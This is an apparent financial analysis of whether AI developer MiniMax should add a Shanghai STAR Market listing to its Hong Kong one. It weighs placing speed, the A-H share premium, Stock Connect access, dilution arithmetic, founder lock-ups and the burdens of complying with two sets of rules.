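MiniMax's July placing shows what it can already do in Hong Kong. The table compares it with a Shanghai offering.

| | Hong Kong placing, July 2026 | Shanghai offering |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 days from agreement to completion | About 20 months from the tutoring filing to trading, on the middle estimate |
| Amount | HK$9.5 billion, plus HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds | Not announced |
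| Main approvals | The board, using shareholders' standing permission | The board, shareholders, the CSRC's Shanghai office, the SSE and the CSRC |
| Price | 9.89% below the previous close | Depends on bids from institutions |

MiniMax's July placing was quick, but the company sold 35.6 million shares for HK$29.40 each below the previous close, so it received about HK$1.05 billion less than they were worth at that price. A Shanghai offering might avoid that discount, but MiniMax would have to wait for its money, and the share price could fall in the meantime. At the 7 December price of HK$175.20, the same shares would have raised HK$6.2 billion, about a third less than in July.

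Hong Kong also limits how often a company can do this. A general mandate normally covers new shares equal to at most 20% of the existing ones. The placing and the bonds, if fully converted, would add 55 million shares, or 17.5% of the April total. MiniMax therefore probably has little room for another quick sale until shareholders renew the mandate, which they normally do at the annual meeting.

Bankers told Shanghai Securities News that model developers keep needing capital after they list, and that a dual listing would let them raise it from both international investors in Hong Kong and industrial investors on the mainland. A second market would help most if Hong Kong investors stopped buying. That is a real possibility, since mainland investors alone withdrew a net HK$28 billion from Hong Kong shares in October 2026.

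Shanghai would still be a poor source of money in an emergency. The first offering takes more than a year to prepare, and later share sales on the STAR Market also go through the exchange and the CSRC. The listing makes more sense as a way to spread fundraising over many years.

### Would mainland investors pay more?

The A–H premium is how much more a company's mainland share costs than its Hong Kong share, after converting both prices into one currency. On 1 December, for example, the chip designer Ingenic traded at 100.91 yuan on the mainland and HK$81.50 in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong price equalled about 68 yuan, so the premium was 48%.

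An index tracks the average premium of mainland shares over Hong Kong shares in companies that have both, with 100 meaning the prices are equal. The index reached 134.26 on 27 October 2026, its highest in about 17 months, and stood at 129.58 on 6 November, according to 东方财富网's *AH股溢价走阔 两地定价逻辑分化* (2026), a Securities Times story. At the November level, mainland shares cost about 30% more on average than the same companies' Hong Kong shares.

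A gap like this can last because shares bought in one city cannot be delivered in the other. If they could, traders would buy in Hong Kong, sell in Shanghai and keep the difference, which would push the two prices together. According to a STAR Market company's draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's document site, its A-shares and H-shares are generally not interchangeable, and no CSRC rule lets holders convert A-shares into H-shares. MiniMax's yuan shares and Hong Kong shares would most likely not be interchangeable either.

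Traders could instead bet on the gap closing by buying in Hong Kong and short selling on the mainland, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. But the mainland restricts short selling, and the gap could widen for years before it closed. Bi Mengran, a fund researcher, told the Securities Times that trading costs, currency risk and limits on cross-border investment were also lasting causes of the gap.

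The two groups of investors also judge companies differently. Bi said international institutions, which dominate Hong Kong, compare Chinese technology companies with their foreign competitors and are wary of high valuations and uncertain prospects. They also react to American interest rates. Mainland investors focus more on Chinese policy and will pay extra for growth. This would favour MiniMax, whose value depends almost entirely on growth.

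However, individual companies vary widely around this average. The table shows seven technology companies on 1 December, taken from an automatically generated list in 中金在线's *智通AH统计|12月1日* (2026).

| Company | Main business | Hong Kong price (HK$) | Mainland price (yuan) | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations Technologies | Chips | 4.75 | 15.76 | 297% |
| Longsys | Memory products | 124.00 | 225.89 | 118% |
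| Ingenic | Chips | 81.50 | 100.91 | 48% |
| Luxshare | Electronics manufacturing | 51.80 | 50.03 | 16% |
| GigaDevice | Memory chips | 267.60 | 242.78 | 9% |
| Innolight | Optical parts for data centres | 589.00 | 512.77 | 4% |
| CATL | Batteries | 329.00 | 220.00 | −20% |

Shares in CATL, the world's largest maker of electric car batteries, were a fifth cheaper on the mainland than in Hong Kong, and those of WuXi AppTec, which does research for drug companies, were about 7% cheaper. The Securities Times attributed such discounts to demand from long-term global funds for China's most dependable companies. The small mainland premiums on Innolight and GigaDevice fit that explanation, as both are leaders in their fields. MiniMax loses money and its share price swings wildly, so it has more in common with the companies whose shares cost more on the mainland. If it became a clear world leader,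 any premium on its mainland shares might shrink or disappear.

Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) described Chinese AI developers as racing to secure higher valuations at home. People in the industry call mainland valuations "fairer", according to 每经网's *港股公司加快“回A”步伐 硬科技资产青睐“H+A”模式* (2026). That assumes the mainland price is the right one. Mainland investors may pay more because they have fewer alternatives, in which case the higher price would benefit the company at their expense.

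Even a large premium might bring MiniMax less money than it appears to. The company receives the offering price, and any gain once trading starts goes to the people who bought the shares. CXMT's shares opened at almost six times their offering price, but CXMT received none of that increase. MiniMax would benefit from a high trading price only if it sold more shares in Shanghai later.

A June commentary on TMTPost argued that a mainland share price would steady MiniMax's valuation when Hong Kong investors turned pessimistic. In October, mainland technology shares did hold up better, but this did not stop Hong Kong shares in the same companies from falling. At 49 technology manufacturers with both kinds of share, the average premium of mainland shares over Hong Kong shares rose by 16.6 percentage points that month.

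The premium could also change before MiniMax lists. Wen Tianna, who runs a Hong Kong investment firm, told the Securities Times that it might stay high or widen if investors remained nervous about AI, and would narrow if mainland money returned to Hong Kong. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, expects dual listings to help narrow the gap, Yicai reported. If Tian is right, companies that list later will benefit less from the premium.

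A small Shanghai offering could also make MiniMax's shares scarce enough to raise their price, leaving early buyers exposed to a fall when more shares become available. 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑧'즈푸AI', 20배 급등 투자스토리 이어갈까* reported that only 2.67% of Zhipu's shares were free to trade in its first six months. Morgan Stanley, HSBC and Goldman Sachs all thought this scarcity had raised the price. In July, Zhipu was still valued at about 790 times its 2025 revenue, and the price fell sharply as more shares became available.

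MiniMax's valuation fell from 425 times its 2025 revenue at the end of May to about 100 times on 7 December. The December multiple was about 34 when measured against first-half revenue, doubled to give a yearly rate. The valuation therefore has less room to collapse than Zhipu's had in July, though it is still high for a business with such thin margins.

### Investors MiniMax can already reach

When MiniMax filed for tutoring in May, most mainland investors had no easy way to buy its shares. Zhang wrote that the listing would give them access to AI companies beyond chipmakers. That argument became much weaker on 6 August, when Stock Connect opened the Hong Kong shares to mainland buyers.

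MiniMax had to be listed for six months and 20 trading days before it could join southbound Stock Connect, according to 中金在线's *港股异动｜Minimax高开5.5% 获纳入港股通标的证券名单* (2026). Its shares rose 17.1% to close at HK$297.20 on their first day in the programme, according to 香港商報's *MiniMax納入港股通首日升17.1% 收報297.2元* (2026).

Mainland investors bought HK$10.6 billion of MiniMax shares in August, more than they spent on either Alibaba or Tencent. By early September they owned 9.7% of the company, according to the financial news service Gelonghui. That is about 34 million shares, at an average price of roughly HK$310.

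These purchases show strong mainland demand, which is encouraging for a Shanghai offering, but they also show that MiniMax can reach that demand without a Shanghai listing. At the 7 December price, 34 million shares were worth about HK$6 billion, so anyone who bought in August and held had lost more than 40%. Some of these buyers may be less willing to buy again in Shanghai.

The listing probably would not let many more individuals buy MiniMax shares either, because Stock Connect opened in 2014 with the same 500,000 yuan minimum for individuals as the STAR Market.

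A Shanghai listing would add the most new buyers among funds. Some mainland funds are allowed to hold only mainland shares, and funds that track a STAR Market index can buy only the stocks in it. These funds cannot buy MiniMax through Stock Connect, but a Shanghai listing could allow them to invest.

Foreign investors would gain little from a Shanghai listing. Stock Connect also lets investors in Hong Kong buy mainland shares, but new listings are not included automatically. *The Stock Connect problem* (Yiu, 2026) reported that Hong Kong investors had been unable to take part in the recent run of mainland AI listings. Foreign institutions with a special licence can buy A-shares directly, but they can already buy MiniMax in Hong Kong, probably for less. Mainland investors would therefore set the Shanghai price almost alone, at least at first.

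### Yuan, state investors and standing at home

A Shanghai offering would raise yuan, which MiniMax could spend on salaries in Shanghai, Chinese chips and Alibaba's cloud services without the cost and risk of exchanging Hong Kong dollars. The benefit is small, because MiniMax can already bring foreign money into the mainland and exchange it, and its overseas sales regularly bring in foreign currency. Yuan funding would matter more if the yuan rose sharply, because each Hong Kong dollar would then buy less in Shanghai.

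The bankers who spoke to Shanghai Securities News also pointed to long-term mainland investors, such as the national social security fund and industry funds. The evidence that such investors matter is good, but there is less evidence that they need a mainland listing. Bae reported that state strategic funds, local government funds and state-owned companies' funds were among the investors who promised to keep their Zhipu shares in July. They had bought those shares in Hong Kong. State-backed investors in MiniMax also said they would keep their Hong Kong shares.

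The argument that a Shanghai listing would improve MiniMax's standing at home rests mostly on chipmakers' experience. On 30 June 2026, Cambricon, a chipmaker that had lost money for years, became the first STAR Market company worth 1 trillion yuan. Bae attributed this to mainland investors' willingness to pay for companies that reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. China Daily reported that the government increasingly sees large language models as a strategic technology comparable to semiconductors, which suggests that investors might treat model developers the same way.

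Zhipu suits this story better than MiniMax. It grew out of Tsinghua University and has long adapted its models to Chinese chips. MiniMax is better known for consumer apps and earns most of its money abroad. Its new M4 model runs on Huawei and Alibaba chips, which strengthens its claim, but investors may still see it as an international software company. A Shanghai listing might also reassure state-owned customers in China, although there is no direct evidence that it would increase sales.

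TMTPost's commentary also explained the listing by saying that MiniMax's early backers want a way to sell. This is the weakest of the arguments, because those backers hold Hong Kong shares, which they have been free to sell since July and could not move to Shanghai. They would benefit only if the Shanghai listing raised the Hong Kong price. Zhipu, by contrast, has 225 million unlisted shares that could become tradable on the mainland after a listing there.

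### How much of the company it would have to sell

MiniMax has not said how much it plans to raise, so the example below uses Zhipu's target of 15 billion yuan. It assumes an exchange rate of 0.865 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar and ignores the costs of the offering.

At the price on 29 May, the day of the tutoring filing:

15 billion yuan ÷ 0.865 = HK$17.34 billion

HK$17.34 billion ÷ HK$840 = 20.6 million new shares

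20.6 million ÷ (313.6 million existing + 20.6 million new) = 6.2% of the enlarged company

At HK$185, roughly the mid-October price, and with the October share count:

HK$17.34 billion ÷ HK$185 = 93.7 million new shares

93.7 million ÷ (352.5 million existing + 93.7 million new) = 21.0% of the enlarged company

To raise the same amount of money, MiniMax would therefore have had to sell a stake more than three times as large in October as in May. At the 7 December price, the stake would be 22%. The yuan has strengthened since May, which would make the October and December stakes slightly larger.

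A mainland premium would reduce the number of shares MiniMax had to sell. The next table starts from HK$185 and shows a 30% premium, close to the November average, and a 20% discount, like CATL's. The last column shows the effect on an investor who owned 1% of MiniMax before the offering, a stake worth HK$652 million, if the business is worth its Hong Kong price plus the new cash.

| Offering price | New shares | New holders' stake | Value of the investor's shares afterwards |
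|---|---|---|---|
| HK$240.50 (30% premium) | 72.1 million | 17.0% | HK$685 million |
| HK$185 (no premium) | 93.7 million | 21.0% | HK$652 million |
| HK$148 (20% discount) | 117.2 million | 24.9% | HK$620 million |

If MiniMax sells the new shares at the Hong Kong price, the investor's shares keep their value. Existing shareholders gain about 5% if the new shares sell at a premium to that price and lose about 5% if they sell at a discount. In all three cases, existing shareholders would lose value if MiniMax later wasted the money.

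The premium would matter less than the share price. A 30% premium would cut the new holders' stake by four percentage points, while the fall from HK$840 to HK$185 raised it by about fifteen. If MiniMax believes its shares will recover, it has a good reason to wait. It could also raise less money. If it raised 5 billion yuan at HK$185 with no premium, new holders would get about 8% of the company.

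The founders would give up little control. If the new shares carried one vote each, buyers in the HK$185 example would own 21% of the company but hold 8% of the votes. The founders' Class B shares would still carry 69% of the votes, compared with 75% in October. The founders' economic stake would shrink along with other existing shareholders'. Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) reported that Alpha EXP Limited, which evidently holds most of Yan's shares, owned 19.96% of the company around the time of the filing. Share issues since then have reduced that stake to about 17.8%, and this offering would reduce it to about 14%.

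### Limits on the money and the founders

MiniMax could spend the money it raised in July on almost any part of its business. Money raised in Shanghai would come with more conditions. Mainland-listed companies must keep the proceeds of an offering in a special bank account, monitored by their sponsor, and spend them on the projects described in the prospectus. They normally need shareholder approval to change those projects. This protects investors but could be awkward for an AI developer, whose plans may change several times in the years between writing a prospectus and spending the money.

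The money raised in Shanghai would also be harder to use abroad. MiniMax would have to exchange yuan for foreign currency under China's currency controls before paying for overseas data centres or staff. This is less of a problem because MiniMax can cover foreign costs with its foreign revenue and use the Shanghai money for costs at home.

Money raised in Hong Kong is easier for MiniMax to handle, partly because MiniMax is a Cayman company. In May 2025 the central bank and the foreign exchange regulator published draft rules on money that Chinese companies raise abroad. According to the law firm Han Kun, the draft covered companies incorporated on the mainland, such as those that issue H-shares, but not red chips, which are incorporated offshore. If the final rules kept that distinction, reincorporating on the mainland to simplify the Shanghai listing would leave MiniMax with less freedom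 to handle money raised in Hong Kong.

The founders could face a much longer lock-up. Under the STAR Market's 2019 listing rules, if a company is unprofitable when it lists, its controlling shareholder, directors, senior managers and core technical staff may not sell their existing shares for three full accounting years. In each of the next two years, the controlling shareholder may sell at most 2% of the company's shares. The restrictions ease once the company makes a profit.

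If MiniMax listed in January 2028, the three-year ban would run to the end of 2031, whereas Yan's current Hong Kong lock-up ends in January 2027. Yan has also said he will take no salary until artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) arrives, according to a headline in 财新网's *MiniMax今起纳入港股通 盘间涨幅最高22.77%* (2026). Outside investors may welcome a founder who cannot sell. The ban could do more harm among senior researchers, who can move to competitors whose shares they would be free to sell. It is uncertain how the exchange would apply these rules to shares that already trade in Hong Kong.

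### Two sets of rules and two prices

MiniMax would have to satisfy two exchanges and two regulators for as long as both listings lasted. Every year it would have to reconcile its international accounts with Chinese standards. The China Securities Regulatory Commission lets red-chip companies use Chinese standards instead, but a company that chooses them for its first application may not switch back after it lists. MiniMax would therefore probably keep using international standards and do the yearly reconciliation.

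MiniMax would also have to publish first- and third-quarter results, which the STAR Market requires in addition to the half-year and full-year results that Hong Kong requires. It would have to release important news in both cities at about the same time, in a form that met both sets of rules. This would be a noticeable burden for a company with so few employees, though small compared with its spending on research. Quarterly figures would help investors, who now wait six months to learn whether a price cut has hurt the company's margins.

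The Shanghai and Hong Kong share prices could differ widely within a single day. After its first five trading days, a STAR Market share can rise or fall by at most 20% a day, while Hong Kong has no such limit. On 4 December MiniMax's shares rose by almost half in Hong Kong before losing most of the gain. In Shanghai, the rise would have stopped at 20%, and mainland investors willing to pay more would have had to wait until the next trading day.

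A lasting price gap would also give the two groups of shareholders conflicting interests whenever MiniMax needed to raise more money. Suppose its shares cost 30% more in Shanghai. Hong Kong shareholders would want the company to sell new shares there, because the higher price would dilute them less. But a Shanghai sale takes months, so if MiniMax needed the money quickly, it would probably sell in Hong Kong again. Mainland shareholders would then see new investors buy the same stake for about a quarter less than the Shanghai price, or even less after the usual placing discount.
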